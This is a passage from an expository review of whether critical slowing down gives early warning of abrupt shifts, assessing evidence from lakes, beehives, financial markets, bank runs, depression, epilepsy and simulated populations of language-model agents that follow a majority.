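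Variance can help, because the same disturbances change the temperature of a larger heat store less. Under constant noise, variance is proportional to 1/(b · C), so doubling the heat capacity C halves it. Rising autocorrelation with falling variance is therefore a reason for suspicion, as it is in the merged satellite records. But if the disturbances also grow stronger, for example because storms reach open water more easily, both indicators can rise. The restoring rate does not help either, because the recovery really has slowed.

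Sea ice can also produce the opposite error, a missed warning. Thin ice grows faster in winter than thick ice because heat escapes through it more easily, which helps it recover from a warm summer. Boers and colleagues explain that the ice therefore becomes more stable as it thins. The feedback from dark water matters only once the area of ice has shrunk substantially, and by then it may be too late to detect a warning. Recovery could speed up for decades before an abrupt loss, or slow down before a gradual one.

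## Long-term monitoring of lakes, plankton and bee colonies

Most people who might use an early warning signal have only routine monitoring records, such as water samples taken every two weeks, yearly counts of nesting birds or temperature readings from a beehive. According to Hastings and colleagues, many proposed warning methods need longer and better data than ecologists have. Several teams have still tested how well the indicators perform on routine records, and some included populations that never shifted so they could count false alarms.

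### Five well-studied lakes

In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) tested the indicators under conditions about as favorable as routine monitoring allows. They chose five lakes in Europe and the United States that had undergone sudden, lasting shifts with fairly well understood causes. In Lake Washington, for example, small fish called smelt ate the shrimp-like animals that fed on water fleas. The water fleas multiplied and grazed down the algae, and the water cleared.

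The team selected 14 variables, such as water clarity or the amount of one kind of alga, and dated each shift with three statistical methods, requiring at least two to agree to within a year. Two variables shifted twice, so 16 records ended at a shift. The indicators were autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness, and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations, which should also rise as recovery slows.

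At least one indicator moved in the expected direction before 14 of the 16 shifts, which is as many as chance would produce. The ratio of slow to fast fluctuations rose in the same ten records as the autocorrelation, so the four indicators were in effect three. If three independent indicators each had an even chance of rising or falling, at least one would move in the expected direction in seven out of eight records on average, or 14 out of 16. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five records, compared with four expected by chance. When Gsell and colleagues compared all 64 trends with surrogate series, only three were significant at more than half of the window lengths they tried.

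Infrequent sampling may explain part of this. The lake records had one value every two weeks or every month, but algae can reproduce within days. If a population recovers in 5 days, monthly samples have an autocorrelation of almost zero. If recovery slows to 20 days, the autocorrelation rises only to 0.22, an increase that is easy to miss in a short record. Many of the measured autocorrelations were indeed low, and some were negative.

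Gsell and colleagues also cut years off the end of each record to see how early a warning would have been visible. In 17 of the 64 cases, the trend had the expected sign even when only three years of data remained. A trend present from the start of a record does not show when the shift will come, so these cases do not establish a long lead time. The team also had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure how often the indicators rise in such lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), by contrast, used a lake near Peter Lake as a reference.

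### Records chosen without regard to the outcome

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, used 126 records of 55 kinds of organism, from algae to pike and seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The records averaged 39 years, and the study did not start from known shifts.

Researchers fitted a smooth curve to each of 126 records and marked a turning point wherever the trend changed between rising, falling and level. They found 81 turning points in 35 of the records and none in the other 91. They treated changes in the trends of variance and autocorrelation as warnings, and counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

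| Outcome | Variance (170 cases) | Autocorrelation (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Warning, but no turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point, but no warning | 38% | 40% |

These percentages show that variance gave a warning before about a fifth of the turning points, and that about 15% of its warnings were correct. Autocorrelation gave a warning before about a quarter of the turning points, and about a fifth of its warnings were correct. The percentages are not false-alarm rates in the usual sense, because they leave out periods in which there was no turning point and no indicator changed.

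Random warnings might have done as well as the indicators. The trend in variance changed 161 times in 4,926 years of records, so a random ten-year period would contain such a change roughly a quarter of the time. Burthe and colleagues also tested whether warnings and turning points were linked in time in the 35 records that had turning points. They found a significant link in two records. An alga's autocorrelation changed one year before its turning point, and the variance for pike changed 11 years before theirs. With two indicators and 35 records, chance could produce three or four such links.

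The scoring was strict in some ways. Burthe and colleagues counted one warning when an indicator began to rise and another when it stopped rising, so a single rise could produce two false alarms. Turning points also need not involve any loss of stability. For example, a bird population that grows until it fills the available nesting sites has a turning point when it levels off, but there is no reason for its recovery from disturbances to slow beforehand. The missed alarms are therefore weak evidence about how well the indicators detect folds. The false alarms matter more to anyone monitoring wild populations, because they suggest that variance and autocorrelation often change with nothing unusual following within a decade.

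### Were the shifts bifurcations?

The same objection applies to surveys of abrupt shifts. If a survey includes a lake that changed suddenly because of a new sewage outlet, the lack of warning will count as a failure of the indicators.

A good indicator can look poor if many of the recorded shifts were not folds. Suppose an indicator detects 80% of approaching folds and gives false alarms in 20% of other cases. If only a quarter of the recorded shifts were folds, it would give a warning before 35% of all the shifts (a quarter of 80% plus three quarters of 20%).

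Litzow and Hunsicker (2016), in *Early warning signals, nonlinearity, and signs of hysteresis in real ecosystems*, found some support for this explanation. In their review of published tests, the indicators did better in systems with demonstrated nonlinear dynamics, which a fold requires. According to slides hosted by PICES, a North Pacific marine science organisation, the review covered 37 tests in 25 systems, of which only six were demonstrably nonlinear, and all eight tests in those six were positive. Litzow and Hunsicker also examined eight records from the northeast Pacific. The four with signs of hysteresis generally showed the expected signals, and the other four did not.

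Eight successes out of eight is a striking result, but studies with positive findings are more likely to be published. Researchers may also be more likely to demonstrate nonlinearity in the systems they have studied most closely, which have the best data.

A more direct test is to classify the shifts first and then score the indicators against them. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, did this for the plankton of nine lakes, treating the algae and the tiny animals in each lake as separate communities. They classed a community's shift as a probable fold if it met three conditions. The community's abundance had to change abruptly over time. It also had to change abruptly when plotted against environmental conditions (a combined measure of temperature, nitrate and phosphorus), with some overlap between the two branches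 as a sign of hysteresis. Finally, the abundance values had to cluster around two levels.

Only four of the 18 communities qualified, each in a different lake. None were in Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where earlier work had reported a regime shift. The four supplied 44 records of individual genera (groups of related species), each cut off before the shift. Another 242 records came from communities that did not qualify.

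O'Brien and colleagues tried many ways of removing trends and seasons, and used those that worked best on the records approaching a shift. Even so, the usual sliding-window indicators for single genera were right about half the time with monthly data and 29% of the time with yearly data. The best group of methods combined several genera and compared each new value of an indicator with its earlier values. It was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%.

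They also tested EWSNet, the neural network that Deb and colleagues had trained on simple models. The table compares two versions of EWSNet with the most consistent single indicator, which uses the mixture of genera that has the strongest autocorrelation.

| Method | Data | Detected before probable folds | False alarms in other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, original scale | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
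| EWSNet, original scale | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, rescaled data | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, rescaled data | Yearly | 8% | 3% |
| Strongest-autocorrelation mixture | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Strongest-autocorrelation mixture | Yearly | 70% | 48% |

The network had a detection rate of 92%, but it also raised an alarm for most of the other records. At the monthly rates, it would give about 40 correct alarms among the 44 records approaching a fold and 194 false ones among the 242 that were not. An alarm would raise the chance that a record was approaching a fold only from 15% to 17%. Rescaling the data made the same network go from nearly always raising an alarm to rarely raising one, which suggests that it was responding largely to the size of the numbers.

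Separating out the probable folds therefore did not make the indicators reliable. The labels could be wrong, and O'Brien and colleagues call them a best guess. Hysteresis is visible only if conditions have at least partly reversed, so some of the 242 records may have been approaching folds that nobody could recognise. But such mislabelling would have to be very common to explain the false alarms. With the indicator from the earlier example, mislabelling a tenth of the records would raise the apparent false-alarm rate from 20% to 26%, and mislabelling half would raise it to 50%.

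The small number of shifts is a more serious limitation. The 44 records come from only four communities, and the genera in a lake share weather and a food web. A community could also slow down without every genus showing it, because some genera may barely move along the slow direction, like the adult prey in the model by Boerlijst and colleagues.

Even if the objection were entirely right, it would support the theory more than its use in forecasting, because lake managers usually do not know in advance what kind of shift is coming. They also cannot check for hysteresis until the lake has shifted and conditions have begun to reverse.

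Marten Scheffer, who led the 2009 review, drew a similar distinction in response to Gsell and colleagues. According to Resource (2017), a magazine at Wageningen University, he said that a shift can never be predicted because it also depends on chance, and that the group now spoke of "indicators of resilience" instead of early warning signals. This more modest claim is easier to defend, but it needs a different test, in which researchers compare the indicators with directly measured recovery times.

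### Ten beehives

Honeybee colonies let researchers test in one system whether slowing occurs, can be measured, and predicts collapse. Colonies infested with *Varroa* mites can die within a year or two, and an inexpensive sensor can record a hive's temperature many times a day. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether these records can warn a beekeeper in time.

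Researchers first considered the health of a single bee. Known influences on a bee's health, such as parasites, toxins and immunity, form positive feedbacks, so a bee could in principle pass through a fold from healthy to sick. But every reliable way of measuring a bee's health kills the bee, so nobody can track its health over time.

A bee colony is easier to study. The simplest model tracks hive bees, which work inside the hive, and foragers, which leave it. The queen's eggs produce more adults when the colony is large, hive bees gradually become foragers, and foragers die at a rate m, the control parameter. As m rises, the colony shrinks smoothly until it reaches zero at a transcritical bifurcation. Two more detailed models, one with food stores and one with extra deaths among young bees, have the same bifurcation. A colony should therefore show critical slowing down if mortality rises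 gradually, but a fast-growing mite infestation may raise it too quickly.

To see whether the slowing could be measured, Proverbio and colleagues simulated the colony at ten death rates between 0.25 and 0.35 per day, just short of the threshold. They checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one death rate to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting signal, even with ten measurements a day. The signal became reliable only with about 1,600 days of data, or more than four years, at each of the ten rates. Even this is optimistic, because the simulation held conditions constant and had no seasons, while a real colony would go through many winters.

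The data on real hives came from a 2018 experiment in northern Italy. Researchers kept two groups of five colonies 4 kilometres apart and treated only one group against mites. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November.

In the daily averages, variance and autocorrelation often rose over time, particularly in the untreated hives. Someone who looked only at those hives might have concluded that the warning signals worked. The AUC scores measure how well each trend separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived, with 0.5 equivalent to chance.

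| Trend in hive temperature | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum | – | 0.48 |

A score of 0.32 means variance tended to rise more consistently in the colonies that survived. Falling mean temperature was the best indicator in both data sets, but ten hives are too few to be sure of the ranking. If each hive counts as one observation, an indicator with no skill would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about three times in ten, so none of these scores is clearly different from chance. The comparison also can't separate the effects of approaching collapse from other effects of the mites or the location, because all the untreated hives stood together.

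The alarms were even less useful than expected from the scores. For the mean temperature, Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that best separated the two groups. This threshold triggered alarms in all five treated hives and only three of the five untreated ones with daily data, and in all ten hives with 20-minute data. They suggest that an imperfect warning a few weeks early could still help a beekeeper if treatment is inexpensive. But if every hive triggers an alarm, the beekeeper might as well treat them all each autumn without using sensors.

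One reason for the poor results is that temperature is only a proxy for the number of bees. Bees actively regulate the hive's temperature, keeping it near 35 °C in summer, which makes it a poor indicator of the colony's decline. In several hives the temperature stayed steady from August to October while the colony shrank, and in others it fell in autumn while the number of bees held steady or grew. Unlike the white noise in the simulations, the temperature fluctuations were also strongly correlated in time from the start, so their autocorrelation had less room to rise.

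These results provide little evidence about whether slowing occurred in the colonies themselves. Researchers estimated the number of bees from how much of each comb the insects covered, but did so only about once a month, which is too infrequent to measure how quickly a colony recovers.

### Comparing the indicators with a simple average

In the colony model, counting the bees would give a much clearer warning than measuring fluctuations in their number. With the study's parameter values, the model gives a stable colony of about 7,400 bees at a death rate of 0.25 and about 260 at 0.35. A beekeeper could see that decline by opening the hive, without waiting 1,600 days at each death rate for a trend in the variance.

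This is partly because the state falls to zero at a transcritical bifurcation, but the average can also move a long way before a fold. In the normal form of the fold, as μ falls from 1 to 0.25, the resting state falls from 1 to 0.5 and the variance doubles. Suppose the noise strength is 0.1 and an observer measures the system for 20 recovery times at each value of μ. The fall in the average is then about 18 times its standard error, while the rise in variance is only about 1.4 times its standard error. An average is much easier to estimate than a variance, but detrending a record before analysis removes the change in the average.

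An average can fall for harmless reasons. All the hives cooled in autumn, whether or not they were about to collapse. But variance and autocorrelation also rise for harmless reasons, so this is not a reason to prefer them. To be worth using, they need to give better warning than the average, which takes no extra computation and requires no theory of bifurcations.

Few tests so far have included this comparison. Gsell, Burthe and O'Brien, each with colleagues, compared the indicators mainly with chance or with one another. In the yeast and rotifer experiments, part of the apparent warning from the coefficient of variation came from the fall in average density.

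The indicators could still improve forecasts where the average shows no sign of a threshold, as in Held and Kleinen's simulated Atlantic. To show the same advantage in field records, researchers would have to test whether adding autocorrelation to a forecast based on the average alone makes it more accurate for systems that were not used to build it.

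## Financial markets and human patients

People react to forecasts about themselves, unlike lakes and bee colonies. If traders expect a share price to fall tomorrow, they sell today, and the price falls today instead. A shortage of data is rarely the problem, because daily prices go back more than a century and recent prices are recorded every few seconds. But it is unclear whether a price can recover slowly when people can make money by speeding up its recovery.

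### Stock indices before crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined three US stock indices (the Dow Jones, S&P 500 and NASDAQ), Germany's DAX and Britain's FTSE. Their Dow data covered the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. For each crash they took 1,000 trading days of prices, ending at least a month before the crash, removed the trend and calculated the indicators over 500-day windows. Autocorrelation showed little or no trend before any crash in the five markets. Variance rose strongly before all four Dow crashes, and less clearly before some crashes in the other US indices.

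Guttal and colleagues infer that crashes are noise-induced transitions in which the disturbances gradually strengthen. They illustrate this with a model that has two stable states:

dx/dt = 3x − x³ + noise

The upper state, at x = √3, represents a high market. Its recovery rate is 6 at any noise strength, so stronger noise does not change the autocorrelation. But doubling the noise strength from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the variance and, by Kramers' formula, cuts the average wait for a crash from about 100 million time units to about 130 time units.

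The team also searched 115 years of daily Dow prices for periods when variance and slow fluctuations both rose with a Kendall's τ above 0.9. They found 16, and counted nine as warnings of a crisis and seven as false alarms. That count is generous, because one of the nine began more than three years before the 1929 crash and another more than four years before the 2000 crash. If a signal counts only when a crisis follows within a year of its start, seven of the 16 were correct. Guttal and colleagues report no missed crises, but they started from the signals and matched each with the nearest recorded crisis, so they could easily have left out a crisis that had no signal.

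In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) analysed four crises with shorter windows. They tested each trend in autocorrelation against 1,000 surrogate series, made by adding up randomly drawn daily price changes. Besides share prices, they analysed the TED spread, which is the gap between the interest rates on loans to banks and to the US government, and the VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate.

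| Crisis and series | τ, 200-day record | p-value | τ, 500-day record | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.045 | −0.57 | 0.838 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.668 | 0.39 | 0.251 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.900 | −0.56 | 0.825 |
| Financial crisis 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 | 0.866 | −0.56 | 0.833 |
| Financial crisis 2008, TED spread | 0.49 | 0.193 | −0.38 | 0.702 |
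| Financial crisis 2008, VIX | −0.60 | 0.872 | −0.51 | 0.825 |

Only the 200-day record before Black Monday passes the usual 5% test, and the trend reverses in the longer record. In 12 independent tests, at least one would pass by chance about 46% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence of slowing.

In the same data, the trend in variability depends on the length of the record, which explains why the two teams disagree. Before the 2008 crisis, the standard deviation of the S&P 500 fell in the 200-day record (τ = −0.76) and rose in the 500-day record (τ = 0.76). Diks and colleagues considered the 500-day windows of the earlier study too long for the trends they expected, but there is no theory of how long the approach to a crash should take.

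In *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016) found a signal in variance but none in autocorrelation, as Guttal and colleagues had. Dakos and colleagues, whose review counts finance among the social sciences, found no social science study with a purely negative result, a category that excludes mixed results such as these.

### Traders who remove the pattern

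Suppose a share is 10% below its usual price and such gaps normally halve in ten days. Buyers can expect to gain more than 5% in that time, so many people will buy and the gap will close almost at once. Because such trading removes slow recoveries, prices stay close to a random walk, in which each day's price is the last one plus an unpredictable step. Diks and colleagues list this among their explanations for the missing signal. The autocorrelation of a random walk is always near 1, so it has little room to rise before a crash.

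Detrending hides this problem. If an analyst smooths a pure random walk with a ten-day bandwidth, as Diks and colleagues used, and subtracts the result, the remainder has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.80. With a 20-day bandwidth, it is about 0.90. The bandwidth alone determines these values, even though they look like slow recovery towards a stable state. Before Black Monday, the measured autocorrelation ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9.

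In a market with no stable state, doubling the size of the daily price steps quadruples the variance of the detrended prices and leaves their autocorrelation unchanged. Guttal and colleagues found this pattern, so it fits such a market just as well as their model with two stable states, and it cannot show that crashes are jumps from one stable state to another.

Houses are slow and expensive to trade and hard to bet against, so predictable patterns should last longer in the housing market. Diks and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tan and Cheong that did find slowing in the US housing market before the 2007–2008 crisis. Guttal and colleagues doubt whether that result would hold under a thorough check of the analysis settings.

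### Currencies every 15 seconds

Daily prices may be too infrequent to show the signal. In *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions in time*, Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018) tested this on the exchange rates of the Australian dollar against the yen from 1995 to 2010 and the Swiss franc against the yen in 2008 and 2009. They sampled prices every 15 or 30 seconds and counted a signal only when autocorrelation, variance and the share of slow fluctuations rose together to unusually high values.

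Signals appeared for up to three days before the largest crash in the data, on 6 October 2008. When Wen and colleagues sampled the same prices less often, most signals became unreliable once measurements were two to five minutes apart, and many vanished beyond ten minutes. A large currency crash can be over in 10 to 15 minutes, so they conclude that many negative results in other fields may come from sampling too slowly. Some signals may also have been lost because the test used 600-hour windows to look for signals that lasted three days.

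The researchers then tested whether the signals predicted large price movements by comparing how often one of the largest 5% of movements followed a recent signal with how often one occurred without a signal. The ratio ranged from 1.7 for autocorrelation in the Swiss franc to 11.9 for variance in the Australian dollar after 2005. The indicator with the highest ratio was also the least dependable. In samples of 250 trading days, it did better than no signal only 66% of the time, compared with more than 70% for every other indicator.

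These results are better evidence for clusters of large price movements than for critical slowing down. Wen and colleagues counted both rises and falls as movements, and turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days in any market. They also chose their settings to give the best results on the same data, and their significance test was too lenient because it compared the real record with shuffled prices.

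In *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils*, Bertschinger and Pfante (2020) compared an indicator of critical slowing down with a plain measure of volatility, a running average of recent squared returns. The slowing indicator measured how much better a model with an accelerating rise in variance fitted recent returns than a model with constant variance. They used an algorithm to date the start of turbulent periods in the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2016.

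| Forecast horizon | AUC of the slowing indicator | AUC of recent volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 7 days | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 28 days | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Only the one-day forecasts were clearly better than chance. Results for 401 individual companies were similar, though volatility performed slightly better on average. Looking for the pattern that precedes a bifurcation therefore added nothing to knowing that the market was already turbulent.

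The slowing indicator had worked much better in a simulated market. In that model, some traders buy shares they consider cheap while others follow trends and copy one another, and the market becomes unstable when too many follow trends. Guttal and colleagues tried a different model of herding, in which optimists turn into pessimists more often when there are more pessimists. In 5,000 simulated runs, they found no consistent rise in any indicator before crashes, so whether herding produces a warning depends on how it arises.

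A recent test on small investors was also negative. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) used the autocorrelation and variance of their daily buying and selling to predict when the effect of large institutions on prices would change direction. The AUC was between 0.504 and 0.560, where 0.5 is chance. However, these statistics were calculated over windows of only 20 days, so each autocorrelation had an error of about 0.2, and the test could have missed moderate slowing.

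### Crashes that take minutes

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes in the first widely known flash crash. *Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes how, once other participants have withdrawn, high-frequency trading programs may rapidly trade the same shares among themselves. The trading volume makes the market look healthy and sets off more automatic selling. Turiel and Aste (2021), in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, found that small simultaneous crashes mostly involve rarely traded shares, while large ones centre on heavily traded shares. They suggest the large crashes may start when the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell withdraw together. Neither paper tests for critical slowing down before a crash.

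In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) tested for critical slowing down in seven crashes of Bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025. Many traders in this market borrow most of what they bet. When losses use up a trader's collateral, the exchange closes the position automatically, and the forced sale pushes the price down and triggers more forced sales. In the largest crash, on 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions across about 1.6 million accounts within hours.

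Garcia Seuma began with that crash. Price autocorrelation did not rise before it, but the autocorrelation of the total value of open bets and of the balance between buyers and sellers often did. Critical slowing down therefore seemed to occur in borrowing and trading rather than in prices. But before the crash of August 2024, the signal appeared in the price and was almost absent from those two variables. Before five of the seven crashes studied, price autocorrelation rose in most of the 39 analysis settings. The other two crashes, in February and October 2025, followed sudden news about tariffs.

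The trends are too small to support the conclusion that slowing precedes crashes that build up gradually but not those that start with a shock. The median τ was 0.05 in August 2024, which counts as a signal, and −0.04 in October 2025, which does not. The significance test treats values from overlapping windows as independent, even though these share data. If each window lasts two hours, two days of data contain about 24 independent values, and τ would vary by about 0.15 by chance alone. Garcia Seuma also did not check how often price autocorrelation rises in ordinary periods.

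The study did run such a check on one indicator, the variance of the ratio between trades started by buyers and trades started by sellers. This variance fell before all six crashes with data, and the falls were mostly larger than those before 300 ordinary moments in the market. The combined probability of this happening by chance was about 5 in a million. This result is much stronger than the one for prices, but variance should rise, not fall, under critical slowing down. Before two of the six crashes, the fall was no larger than many in ordinary periods, so Garcia Seuma does not regard the indicator as an alarm for individual crashes.

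### Bank runs

A crash may also be a jump between two sets of expectations. Suppose 100 people each deposit one unit of money in a bank, which lends it all out. The loans will repay 110 units next year but would fetch only 70 if the bank sold them today. Everyone gets paid if they all wait, but if they all withdraw today, the bank runs out after 70 payments. Each depositor should therefore do what they expect the others to do, which makes either expectation self-fulfilling.

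The bank can survive 17 withdrawals today because its remaining loans will still cover the remaining deposits, but an 18th would ruin it. Suppose some borrowers get into difficulty and the loans will repay only 103. The limit then falls to six withdrawals. The bank is much more fragile, but on a normal day two or three people still withdraw money for ordinary reasons, and their withdrawals do not affect anyone else's. Like a fold with a sharp corner, the bank shows no critical slowing down.

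Warning signs could precede the run if fear spread gradually. Suppose each withdrawal prompts b more the next day, on average, as neighbours hear about it. The lag-1 autocorrelation of daily withdrawals is then b. When b is 0.2, a burst of withdrawals fades within a day. When b is 0.9, it takes more than nine days to shrink to 37% of its size, and at b = 1 it no longer fades. This is ordinary critical slowing down, and it would show in the bank's own records, though possibly not in its share price.

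The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 has features of a run. According to the Bank for International Settlements, doubts about investment banks that relied on short-term borrowing had grown since Bear Stearns nearly failed early that year. When lenders lost confidence in Lehman, they cut off its funding and forced it into bankruptcy. Its vulnerability had therefore built up over months before it abruptly lost funding.

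Expectations also complicate the use of any warning that works. Diks and colleagues point out that people may respond to a signal by selling, which could start or speed up the crisis. Officials may instead respond by preventing it. If six of an indicator's ten alarms correctly identify dangerous situations and officials defuse four of those situations, the indicator will appear to have had two successes and eight false alarms. This problem doesn't arise with ice cores or beehives. A market indicator may therefore perform differently once it is published than it did on old data.

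### Looking beyond prices

If prices are the wrong variable, the signal may be in the connections between parts of the financial system. Quax and colleagues (2013) studied interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one. Swaps last from one year to 30, and the researchers measured how far information in the price of the shortest contract carried over to longer ones. In daily data from about 1998 to 2011, this distance rose before Lehman's bankruptcy, first crossing the warning threshold 118 trading days ahead for dollar swaps and 67 days ahead for euro swaps. Autocorrelation gave no sustained warning at most window lengths.

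The result concerns a single collapse, and the threshold was so low that a group of warnings appeared about once every three years. *Flickering in Information Spreading* also looks for warnings in networks of information flow between markets. Guttal and colleagues found that the stock prices of most pairs of companies in the Dow moved together more closely before the 2008 crash, although the individual companies showed no consistent slowing.

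These explanations predict different things. If traders remove predictable patterns, slowing should be missing from prices but present in quantities that are harder to profit from, such as bank withdrawals. It should also appear in prices where trading is slow or restricted, as may have happened in housing. If crashes are jumps between expectations, withdrawals and borrowing should show no slowing either, even as banks become able to survive fewer withdrawals. If prices are the wrong variable, another variable should consistently show slowing before crashes but not in ordinary times. Garcia Seuma's results count against the simplest version of this last explanation, because the variable that carried the signal differed between crashes.

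The most informative evidence would be how markets recover from disturbances with a known cause. A fund sometimes has to sell a large block of shares because its investors want their money back, not because of news about the companies. Researchers could time how long the price, the number of waiting buyers and other traders' borrowing take to recover after many such sales. If the number of buyers recovered more and more slowly before crashes while the price recovered as fast as ever, traders would be hiding a real loss of stability. If none of the three recovered more slowly, a jump in expectations would better explain the crashes.

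### Depression

Doctors can follow individual patients and compare each with their own past. Health accounts for 22.6% of the empirical papers that Dakos and colleagues reviewed, compared with 14.6% for climate. However, many of the health papers use an indicator designed to detect the onset of diseases such as cancer and do not measure slowing.

Van de Leemput and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression*, asked several hundred healthy and depressed people to rate their emotions several times a day for about a week. Shifts into or out of depression were more likely in people whose emotions were more persistent, more variable and more strongly correlated with one another. But the study compared different people, and someone whose moods have always been slow to change may also have always been prone to depression, without being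 near a threshold.

Researchers have to follow the same person over time to show slowing. In *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression*, Wichers and colleagues (2016) followed one man who had been depressed before. He rated his moods up to ten times a day for 239 days, while his doctors gradually reduced his antidepressants without telling him when. The autocorrelation and variance of his ratings rose before his symptoms suddenly worsened. Researchers cannot tell from one patient how often the same rise occurs without a relapse. Reducing the drug may also change how moods fluctuate, whether or not depression returns.

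Later studies of more people have been less encouraging. Helmich and colleagues followed people in treatment for depression for several months and found that the indicators rose before only some of the sudden changes in their symptoms. Snippe and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states with statistical process control*, instead watched for each person's average ratings to rise above their usual level. The average may give a clearer warning than the indicators, as in the bee colonies.

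### Epileptic seizures

Seizures allow a better test because they recur, so researchers can count hits and false alarms for each patient. Two teams reached opposite conclusions. Wilkat and colleagues (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analysed brain recordings covering 105 seizures in 28 people. They compared variance and lag-1 autocorrelation before seizures with values at other times, using surrogate data to check for chance results, and found no sign of slowing. Maturana and colleagues (2020), in *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, used much longer recordings from electrodes implanted in 14 people. They found that the same two indicators rose and fell over hours and days, and that seizures were more likely at certain points in these cycles.

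Both results could be right, because a patient's risk may change slowly over days while the last minutes or hours before a seizure look the same as high-risk periods without one. Recordings that last a few days would then miss the slow cycle, and comparing the final hours before a seizure with the rest of a high-risk day would show no difference.

The cycles may also arise because the indicators partly follow sleep. Suppose a patient sleeps for a third of the day and has 80% of their seizures asleep. Any measurement that distinguishes sleep from waking would flag 80% of the seizures while raising the alarm only a third of the time, even if it had nothing to do with a loss of stability. Maturana and colleagues also combined the indicators with counts of abnormal electrical bursts, so their best estimate of risk does not rest on slowing alone. To show that slowing helps, researchers would have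 to find that adding autocorrelation improves a forecast based on the time of day, the patient's sleep and the usual cycle of their seizures. Doctors could also measure recovery directly by sending a weak electrical pulse through the implanted electrodes and timing how long the brain's response takes to fade.

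## Simulated populations of language-model agents

Researchers can rerun a simulated society of language-model agents with one condition changed, which they cannot do with a real market crash. Each agent is a program that describes a situation to a large language model and uses the reply as the agent's decision. Researchers can also copy the agents, change their instructions and record everything they do. This should make them good subjects for studying critical slowing down, but so far there is more theory than measurement.

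### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between two opinions, with no reason to prefer either. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked it which opinion to support. A round has as many steps as there are agents, so each agent chooses once per round on average.

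Let m be the population's average opinion, counting one opinion as +1 and the other as −1. An evenly split population has m = 0, and a unanimous one has m = 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high β they almost always join the larger side. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and leaned slightly against small majorities. Spins follow the same rule in the mean-field model of a magnet.

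An equation for the whole population follows from this rule. The chosen agent's new opinion is tanh(βm) on average, and its old one was m, so

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm − (βm)³/3, which gives

dm/dt ≈ −(1 − β)m − β³m³/3

This is the normal form of a pitchfork bifurcation, with its threshold at β = 1. Below the threshold, the even split is stable and its recovery rate is 1 − β. Above it, the population drifts towards one of two majorities, at about m = ±√(3(β − 1)) near the threshold. The transition is harmless because the majority grows gradually from zero, but critical slowing down precedes it too.

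The noise comes from the agents' own random choices. In an evenly split population of N agents, about half of all choices reverse the agent's opinion, and each reversal moves m by 2/N. The N choices in a round therefore add N × ½ × (2/N)² = 2/N to the variance. Putting σ² = 2/N and k = 1 − β into the usual formula, σ²/(2k), gives

variance = 1/(N(1 − β))

The table applies these results to 10,000 agents, with one measurement per round. The last column shows how many agents above 5,000 the larger side typically has.

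| β | Recovery time in rounds | Variance of m | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Typical surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.61 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.82 | 112 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 158 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 224 |

As β rises from 0.5 to 0.95, recovery takes ten times as long and the variance grows tenfold. These figures are derived rather than observed. De Marzo and colleagues measured how agents respond to a majority, but not recovery times near the threshold, and their largest population had 1,000 agents. They found that populations of GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity about as fast as the magnet model predicts. This supports the equation, but only at a β of about 3.75, which is far from the threshold.

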